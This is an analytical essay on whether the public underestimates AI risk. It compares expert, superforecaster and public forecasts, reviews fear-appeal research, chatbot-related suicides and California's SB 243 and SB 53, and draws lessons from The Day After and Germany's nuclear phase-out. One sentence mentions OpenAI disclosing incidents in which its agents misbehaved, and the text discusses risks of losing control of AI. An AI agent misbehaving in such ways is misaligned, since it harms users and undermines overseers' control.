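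American results also don't carry over to other countries. Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans. If the public underestimates AI risk in some countries, the United States may not be the most likely one.

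### How likely is a serious disaster?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) answer the same questions. The members of the public are mostly keen participants in previous research, and their answers are weighted to match the American population.

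The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the median expert put the chance at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks, and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure such as power grids.

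This is the best evidence that the public underestimates how likely a serious AI risk is. The two informed groups gave similar estimates despite their different backgrounds, and they have some record of being right. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on the short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and both did much better than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

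Two things limit the significance of the gap. First, the medians do not show how widely the experts' estimates varied. Some experts surely said 35 per cent or less, so an individual who gives that answer is within the range of informed opinion. Second, the error is less than a factor of two, which makes little practical difference. Most precautions that are worthwhile at 62 per cent are also worthwhile at 35. A government that took 35 per cent seriously, for example, would already want to protect its power grid.

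The public's 35 per cent also makes the YouGov result hard to take literally. Anyone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity must think it at least as probable that AI will kill 50 people. I suspect many respondents used "likely" to express alarm rather than a probability above one half, although the results could also differ because the samples were different or because people expect AI to destroy humanity after 2050.

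The public and experts differed more on how fast AI is improving. In a survey wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a benchmark kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model can complete at least 80 per cent of the time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

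The public's date for reaching eight hours already looked wrong before the survey closed. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened, but on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. That was longer than the 3 hours the public had forecast for the end of 2026, and close to the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours. Reaching eight hours from there would take less than one and a half doublings, and the public's date would allow more than ten years for that.

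The experts thought the speed of AI progress and the level of risk were closely connected, though someone can expect slow progress and still think the risk is high. They put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI about five times higher if progress up to 2030 is rapid than if it is slow, mainly because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. People who expect AI to do eight-hour tasks in 2037 will tend to think there is plenty of time to adapt.

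The public seems to expect less capable AI than the experts do, yet the same respondents were less hopeful about its effects. Forty-two per cent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and about 70 per cent of superforecasters. About two thirds of both the public and the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships.

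### When the experts disagree

Estimates of the gravest dangers depend far more on which experts are asked. The most alarming figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each AI risk they knew about, the specialists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. After each round, they could read one another's ratings and reasons and revise their own.

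On average, respondents gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures against them. They gave the highest estimate, 21.5 per cent, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21 per cent for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Their estimate for unintended misinformation was 12.8 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they did not ask for the joint probability and catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent.

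"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is not very high. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would pass $100 billion, although AI is responsible for only part of those losses. An expert who expected a wave of AI-assisted fraud could have assigned the same number of points to "catastrophic" as one who expected a pandemic from an engineered virus.

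The averages are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine experts out of ten say 2 per cent and the tenth says 90, the mean is nearly 11 per cent and the median is 2. Saeri and colleagues report that the specialists disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks are likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

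In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much more severe outcome, in which AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid. By 2100 the figures were 2 and 10 per cent. Much of the difference from the MIT figures must come from the stricter definition.

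Even with the definition held fixed, informed people disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert on AI gave a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe of this size from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent. Their similar accuracy on short-term questions doesn't tell us whom to believe about the long term. (Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, which may be a reason to lean towards the higher figure.)

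For a catastrophe on this scale, any public estimate from about 2 to 12 per cent falls within the range of informed opinion. If the 53 per cent in the YouGov poll meant what they said, it would be fairer to say they overestimated the likelihood of extinction than underestimated it.

### Worry without priority

Many people were worried about AI by June 2025, but they ranked it low among public problems. That month the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, found this in a survey of people in five countries. YouGov's result a few months later is compatible with this, because its question did not ask people to compare AI with the cost of living or health care.

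In Pew's 2024 surveys, about six in ten members of the public and 56 per cent of the experts worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much. This is one of the few questions on which the two groups hardly differed. But this concern puts little pressure on politicians if it does not decide how people vote.

Whether the low rank was a mistake depends on how much harm more money or attention could have averted. Saeri and colleagues partly answered this by also asking for estimates that assumed governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of a catastrophe fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities, and from 21 to 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks.

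Cutting the chance of a $100 billion loss by about 9 percentage points is worth about $9 billion on average. Even if the specialists were too pessimistic and the real cut were a tenth as large, it would still be worth about $900 million, and more if the catastrophe involved a million deaths. On those figures, quite expensive safety programmes would pay for themselves.

The study's weakness is that it told the specialists the efforts were cost-effective, which is what a finance ministry would want to find out. It did not name any efforts, so one specialist may have pictured stricter testing of new models and another a treaty. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. They also did not compare AI with other problems, so their figures cannot show that AI should have ranked above, say, health care.

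The experts also disagreed on which AI risk should come first. When each chose the three that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks led with only 27 per cent. Experts too, it seems, can worry about one risk but rate another as more dangerous. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by estimated severity.

The case that the public ranks AI risks too low is strongest for cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure. Experts and superforecasters both think a major disaster of one of these kinds is more likely than not by 2050, the public thinks it less likely than they do, and engineers already know many of the defences. The public already worries more about job losses than the AI experts Pew surveyed do. How high human extinction should rank depends on its probability, which experts disagree about, and on whether any known measure would reduce it.

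## Experiments on frightening messages about AI

If people worry about AI but don't treat it as a priority, campaigners who want governments to act sooner have to decide whether making the public more afraid would help. Psychologists have tested fear appeals, messages that try to change beliefs or behavior by showing a threat, since the 1950s. Most of these experiments were about health, but political scientists have more recently tested warnings about automation and AI.

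### Fear and efficacy

In the 1992 paper *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, communication researcher Kim Witte sought to explain why fear appeals sometimes fail. According to Witte's extended parallel process model, people who hear a warning judge how severe the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether an effective response exists and whether they could carry it out.

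People who feel threatened and able to act try to control the danger. For example, a woman who hears a warning about breast cancer books a scan if she knows where to get one. People who feel threatened but helpless try to control their fear instead. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* describes them as distancing themselves from the risk or denying it. So more fear should lead to more action when people feel able to act, and to less when they feel helpless.

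Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied the model to environmental risks as well as health, and it extends easily to AI. Someone who hears that AI may kill everybody, and can think of nothing to do about it, may well decide that the people warning them are cranks.

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of experiments covering 248 samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder message or none. On average, the frightening message moved people towards what it recommended by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group would be more persuaded than about 61 per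 cent of the comparison group.

Efficacy statements mattered, though less than Witte's model implies. The average effect was 0.43 when the message told people that they could carry out the recommended response or that it would work, and 0.21 when it did not. Some messages did backfire. In one experiment, a frightening message urging people with bulimia to seek help had an effect of 1.40 with an efficacy statement and −0.60 without one, but each comparison involved only 22 people. The average across all 154 samples without efficacy statements was still positive, so frightening messages that lack them are usually just less effective.

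Two other results bear on warnings of catastrophe. Messages that stressed how severe a harm was, but not how likely the listener was to suffer it, changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. That estimate is imprecise, but it gives campaigners no reason to make a warning as frightening as possible.

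### From personal health to public policy

The difference in subject between cancer and AI may not matter much by itself, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found about the same average effect in 43 samples that were not about health (0.31) as in 202 that were (0.28). But only 13 samples dealt with the environment or society, and most of the research was about getting people to change their own behavior.

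An honest efficacy statement is harder to write for an AI policy campaign than for a vaccine. A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit, but a voter who writes to a legislator about AI makes all the effort, shares any benefit with everybody else and will probably change nothing. Voters must also agree on which measure to support, and they have reason to be suspicious. Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026), in *From Emotion to Expression*, describe a tradition in political science that treats fear as a tool leaders use to justify extraordinary measures. A listener who suspects this may discount the warning. However, fear appeals worked better for single actions (0.43) than for repeated ones (0.21), which favors policy campaigns because signing a petition takes much less persistence than giving up smoking.

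Even in health, frightening messages can change people's attitudes without changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and concludes that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, the frightening version of a flipchart made no difference to how many people got the tetanus vaccine.

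### Warnings about jobs

The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether a warning about technology changes what people want from government. In three experiments, Zhang told Americans how many jobs automation might eliminate. Axios reported in *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) that participants' opposition to trade and immigration did not change, even after they read evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs. Their support for retraining programmes did not increase either. Zhang published the results in 2022 as *No Rage Against the Machines*. Ladreit also found, in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, that a story about automation did not raise Americans' support for government intervention.

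In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Zhang tested whether warnings about AI have more effect when the threat seems closer. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of occupations by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining. An earlier date generally made no difference.

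Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the researchers thought participants may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, a campaigner who insists on the most alarming date may fail to persuade people, even if that date proves right.

A message can also change people's views in opposite directions, so that its average effect is zero. In a survey of Americans and Germans, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave some respondents scientific information about automation's likely effects on work. Those respondents became less concerned, but their demand for policy rose or fell depending on what they had believed beforehand.

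A larger experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), did find an effect. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician who was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced about automation and AI. In the control group, which read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

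The pessimistic politician also promised policies to protect workers, so readers saw the threat and a response together. That fits Witte's model, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the promise explains their different results. The results also depend on the question asked. Battiston and colleagues got their clearest result when they asked whether politicians should intervene at all. When they asked which policy people preferred, all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. Menon and Zhang had asked only about particular policies. A warning may persuade people that politicians should act without persuading them to support any one measure.

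Battiston and colleagues also measured whether people would act on their views. About 43 per cent of respondents said they intended to sign one of three petitions, but only around 3 per cent of the whole sample signed one on Change.org. Just over half of the signatures went to the balanced petition, and 36 per cent to the pessimistic one. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little to gain from campaigning on AI, because it shifts opinions without mobilising or dividing voters.

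A warning may work better when it is personal. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected their support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

### Does talk of doom distract?

Critics also object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from immediate harms. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and a *Washington Post* article in which critics complained that people worried about AI catastrophe were obsessed with one kind of disaster and ignored many others.

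Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024. Participants were in the United States, except for half of the May sample, who were in Britain. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a prediction after seeing the data.

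Each treatment group read five headlines with opening texts about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between the treatment groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

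The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. With 69 registered hypotheses, some effects would look significant by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Month and scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
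| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | No, narrowly |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe and did not consistently lower any rating of immediate harms. The only result that favours the distraction claim is the fall in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger June experiment, the estimate was a slight rise. If anything, people who read about extinction also tended to think AI more capable of causing immediate harms.

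This is good evidence that people can become more worried about one danger from AI without becoming less worried about another. It agrees with the British survey in which the pandemic hardly reduced concern about climate change. But respondents gave their ratings right after reading a few headlines, and unlike legislators short of time, they did not have to choose between the dangers. The critics were complaining partly about the priorities of politicians, universities and newspapers, which an experiment on the public cannot measure. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made the suitably limited claim that talk about long-term risks does not automatically distract from present ones.

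In the June experiment, participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, as most experts would. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though a threat to humanity is worse than biased decisions or misinformation on almost any view. This may be another case of people's feelings not increasing in proportion to the size of a disaster. If so, warnings that focus on how likely a catastrophe is will not correct people's underestimation of how bad it would be.

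A longer and more personal argument may change minds much more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard event where the audience heard a talk and a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. A before-and-after survey can't show how much of the rise would last or how much came from a wish to agree with the speakers, and few voters will attend such an event.

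### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages warning about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, to find out which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

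Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, which did well regardless of wording. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. They ranked worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, a less uniform result than the abstract's claim that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in all demographics.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The result supports the kind of campaign that such organisations run, which is a reason for caution. But the team had no obvious wish for messages about existential risk to perform badly, because they take that risk seriously and want public pressure over everyday harms to lead to rules that also reduce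 it.

The method is a bigger limitation. Respondents had to choose among messages, so the scores show only which messages did better than others. The existential messages could have had a large effect and still come last, or all 18 could have had no effect. There was also no control group, and the Change.org petitions show that what people say they are willing to do can differ greatly from what they do. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. This fits the experiments in which warnings about automation raised concern but not support for policies. Jobs may therefore be a poor theme for a campaign that wants new laws.

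Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The first looks weak, because Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions about messages that mention death and confirmed none of them. Such messages still persuaded people, including when researchers measured the effect more than two weeks later. Low efficacy seems at least as good an explanation. A parent can imagine a rule that would make a chatbot safer for a child, but most people have no idea what would stop AI from causing human extinction.

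### The chatbot deaths and California's law

Real events have tested some of these ideas. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in late August, and the company has denied responsibility.

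Trippenbach and colleagues compared Google searches over the four years to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk, but were still rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through both that statement and the British government's AI safety summit that November. In late August 2025, searches for "AI regulation" and "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly. A concrete harm therefore seems, if anything, to have drawn some attention to the more distant risk of extinction.

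Google reports these figures relative to one another, so they do not show how many people searched, and they end too soon to show whether the interest lasted. The jump probably reflects new attention more than new worry, since 69 per cent of parents in the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries that June were already worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

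State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, in January 2025, seven months before the searches rose, so this attention does not by itself explain the law. The Setzer case came early enough that it could have influenced the bill's origin. The Raine case could have helped only in the last stages before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025.

SB 243 requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled. Companies must also publish a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

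Nobody knows how often chatbots contribute to suicides. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure measures how many vulnerable people use the product, not how many it harmed or helped. A few vivid deaths may lead the public to overestimate the danger because such cases are easy to recall (the availability heuristic), and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend these stories to campaigners regardless of how common the harm is. In this case an overestimate would have done little damage, because a crisis procedure costs little.

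Newsom vetoed a more restrictive bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless companies could rule out certain foreseeable harms. He objected that it might amount to a total ban for minors. Cass Sunstein's worry that frightened people demand bans was therefore reasonable, even though this bill failed. Whether the veto left children better off depends on how much good the chatbots do them, and there was little evidence either way.

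The episode is mixed evidence for the forecast that anger over everyday harms can lead to rules against catastrophic ones. Trippenbach and colleagues hoped for safety testing before release, independent audits and rules on liability, and warned that campaigns might get no further than shallow measures such as parental controls. SB 243 created a right to sue, but legislators removed a requirement for regular outside audits before passing the bill, and the law does not require testing for catastrophic risks.

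California did act on those risks that autumn through a separate law, SB 53, which Newsom signed two weeks before SB 243. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law grew out of an earlier bill that Newsom had vetoed and a report he had commissioned from experts. Hardly anyone was searching for "AI extinction" at the time, so public pressure was evidently not necessary to pass a modest law.

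The forecast that people respond to messages about jobs and children held up better in 2026, when candidates of both American parties campaigned on those issues. But when Trippenbach and colleagues tested warnings about losing control of AI, the warnings had to rely on imagined examples. By 2026 they could cite real ones, because OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents misbehaved.

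## Fear of nuclear war and fear of nuclear power

Both sides in the argument over AI cite nuclear history. Those who want more warnings credit frightening films with helping to prevent nuclear war. StarTalk's *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War* makes this claim in its title and also discusses whether AI should control weapons of mass destruction. Those who want AI to develop faster point to nuclear power. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power and called that principle perhaps the worst mistake Western society had made in his lifetime.

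One of the films, *The Day After*, grew out of fear of nuclear power. Brandon Stoddard, an executive at the American network ABC, thought of a drama about nuclear war after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a power plant.

### What *The Day After* changed

*The Day After* follows ordinary people in and around Kansas City before and after Soviet missiles strike. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983, a record for a television film. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties and hoped to gain recruits, while supporters of nuclear deterrence expected the film to cause hysteria.

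Before the broadcast, Americans already had a grim view of nuclear war. Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. Nationally, about 70 per cent rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most people seldom worried about it. Fiske points out that a cancer patient with similar odds would normally be very upset. People therefore seem to have worried too little, given their own estimates.

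The film made people think more about nuclear war, but only for a few weeks. People who had not watched it also thought about nuclear war more, so the publicity probably mattered as much as the film. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that the film had its largest effects on less educated viewers, who thought and worried more about nuclear war afterwards. In their study and one other, people also became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and their own survival.

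More than a dozen studies, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country, found that the film had no effect on views about arms control or defence spending. One reason is that 77 per cent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for an increase. Another is that the film did not propose a policy.

For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the night of the broadcast, before and after the film. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Ronald Reagan, whose arms build-up the freeze campaigners opposed. Some respondents may have been reacting to Secretary of State George Shultz, who defended the government's policy on ABC straight after the film.

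In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. People had become less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a nuclear war, but more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities. Fiske's review had reported essentially no effect on this kind of confidence, so the evidence on confidence is mixed. The rise in intentions led to little action. Some people contacted antinuclear groups, mainly for information, and ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers.

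People who think more often about a danger may respond to it in different ways, depending on what they believe would help. Fiske describes two small groups of Americans who were unusually active. Antinuclear campaigners thought that people could prevent a nuclear war but could not survive one. Survivalists thought the reverse, so they built shelters and stored food. A film that gets both groups thinking about nuclear war is likely to lead the campaigners to write more letters to Congress and the survivalists to build more shelters.

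The film also came too late to explain the growth of the freeze movement. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) reports that Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982. That June, hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear weapons in New York. *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) argues that the freeze campaign attracted millions of people because it offered them credible hope, and that many left once they no longer thought a freeze would work. The article offers little direct evidence for this, but the argument fits the experiments in which fear appeals worked better when people believed in the remedy.

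Powell also describes a study of American high-school seniors that separated concern about nuclear war from despair. Seniors who often worried about nuclear war were more inclined to take part in politics, while those who thought annihilation was likely and doubted that humanity would survive were less inclined. The two attitudes were uncorrelated, so a campaign could in principle increase concern without increasing despair. However, a survey cannot show whether the attitudes or the political inclinations came first, and unhappy teenagers may simply have expected the worst.

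### Reagan and the missiles

If the film affected arms control, it may have done so through Reagan, who watched a tape of it at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983) for 10 October, he wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". But he concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. On 18 November he described the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to present it as a reason to continue that policy.

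His staff had been thinking along the same lines. Kevin Hopkins (1983), who directed the White House Office of Policy Information, wrote a memorandum on how to respond to *The Day After*. He advised supporters of strong defences not to dispute the film's politics or its picture of nuclear war, but to admit that nobody could win such a war and shift the argument to how to prevent one. A draft television address for Reagan, attached to the memorandum, argued that a freeze would still leave thousands of warheads aimed at American cities. It called for a strong deterrent and negotiated cuts, and offered hope of a missile shield. Hopkins was using the same fear to support the policy that the freeze campaigners opposed.

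Reagan did not change course straight away. He still placed new missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union left talks on intermediate-range missiles in protest three days after the broadcast. More than a year passed before the two countries resumed negotiations on nuclear arms. Nicholas Meyer, the film's director, had hoped to stop Reagan from winning a second term, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states in 1984.

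In December 1987, however, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the first to eliminate a whole class of nuclear weapons. Lawfare's *The Chatter Podcast* credits the film with changing Reagan's thinking about nuclear war and so helping to change the course of history. In *Can anybody hear us?* (Brunet and Fryers, 2023), the historian Luc-André Brunet counts the film as one of many influences on Reagan's more conciliatory approach to Moscow from the autumn of 1983.

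The timing makes it hard to say more than that. In early November 1983, the Soviet military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for the start of a nuclear attack. On 18 November, Reagan attended a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war that he called "most sobering". He wrote the same day that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. Any of these events, or Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985, could explain Reagan's later conduct.

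Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons before the film came out. Granieri points out in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that Reagan proposed the "zero option", the elimination of intermediate-range missiles, in November 1981. Melvyn Leffler argues in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) that Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons and avoid Armageddon mattered more than his arms build-up. Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting an agreement. The film may have made Reagan's fear more vivid, but it deserves little credit for the treaty.

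There is a better case that years of public protest had some influence. Granieri recounts that in October 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger recommended the zero option partly as a bold plan to win over world opinion. A 1983 Defense Department paper argued for keeping it because it gave European opponents of the new missiles a stake in the negotiations. These officials wanted to manage the protests more than satisfy them, but the proposal they defended became the basis of a treaty.

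The two countries later made much deeper cuts. Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* puts their combined arsenals at about 60,000 warheads in 1986 and 8,000 in 2018. The end of the Cold War explains much of that fall. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, long after public fear of nuclear war had subsided.

### Closing reactors after Fukushima

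On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. About 250,000 people protested against nuclear power in Germany over the following days and weeks. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government took eight older reactors offline almost at once. By May it had decided to close those eight for good and the other nine by 2022. (The last three ran until April 2023.)

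*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimated the cost of the first ten closures. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from 2010 to 2017, including demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output. They used the model to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the closures. From the difference, they identified which plants had replaced the lost nuclear power, and then estimated the health effects of the additional pollution.

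Jarvis and colleagues found that coal and net imports of electricity had replaced most of the output lost in Germany's nuclear phaseout. In an early version of their study, described in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, they found that air pollution from the switch killed about 1,100 more people a year. These deaths accounted for $8.7 billion of the total annual cost of $12.2 billion. In the published version, they put the total lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, but still attributed most of it to deaths from air pollution.

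The estimate compares what happened with what would have happened had the reactors stayed open, so it could be right even though coal-fired output stayed roughly constant between 2010 and 2017 and Germany's net electricity exports rose from 3.5 to 33.5 terawatt-hours a year. Renewable capacity more than doubled over those years, and with the reactors still running, the new wind and solar power could have displaced coal instead of replacing lost nuclear output. But no one can observe what would have happened, and if closing the reactors also strengthened support for renewables, the estimate is too high. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) doesn't mention this uncertainty when it says that the closures killed thousands.

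The total also depends on the value placed on each death. The early figures imply about $8 million per death. Someone who counted years of life lost might choose a lower value, since air pollution mostly kills people who are old or already ill, but halving the value would still leave a total of nearly $8 billion.

A more serious objection is that the estimate measures the cost of abandoning nuclear power, which Germans had debated since the 1970s, and not just the cost of panic after Fukushima in 2011. An earlier government agreed in 2000 to close every reactor by about 2022. Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest ones into the 2030s, then returned to a version of the old plan after Fukushima. Under the old plan, some of the ten reactors would have closed by 2017 anyway.

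The danger of an accident was probably too small to justify the closures. Suppose an accident in Germany would cost €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. Closing the ten reactors at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year would be worthwhile only if together they had a 1.5 to 4 per cent chance of such an accident each year. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 700 years, a chance of 0.14 per cent a year. Even if an accident cost €1 trillion, the chance would have to be at least 0.3 per cent a year for the closures to be worthwhile. This calculation leaves out the cost of nuclear waste, but Jarvis and colleagues also conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the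 danger to think the closures worthwhile.

Reactors had supplied about 30 per cent of Japan's electricity. World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* reports that all of them had stopped within 14 months of the accident, while the country changed its safety rules. Power companies burned more imported fuel, and electricity became more expensive.

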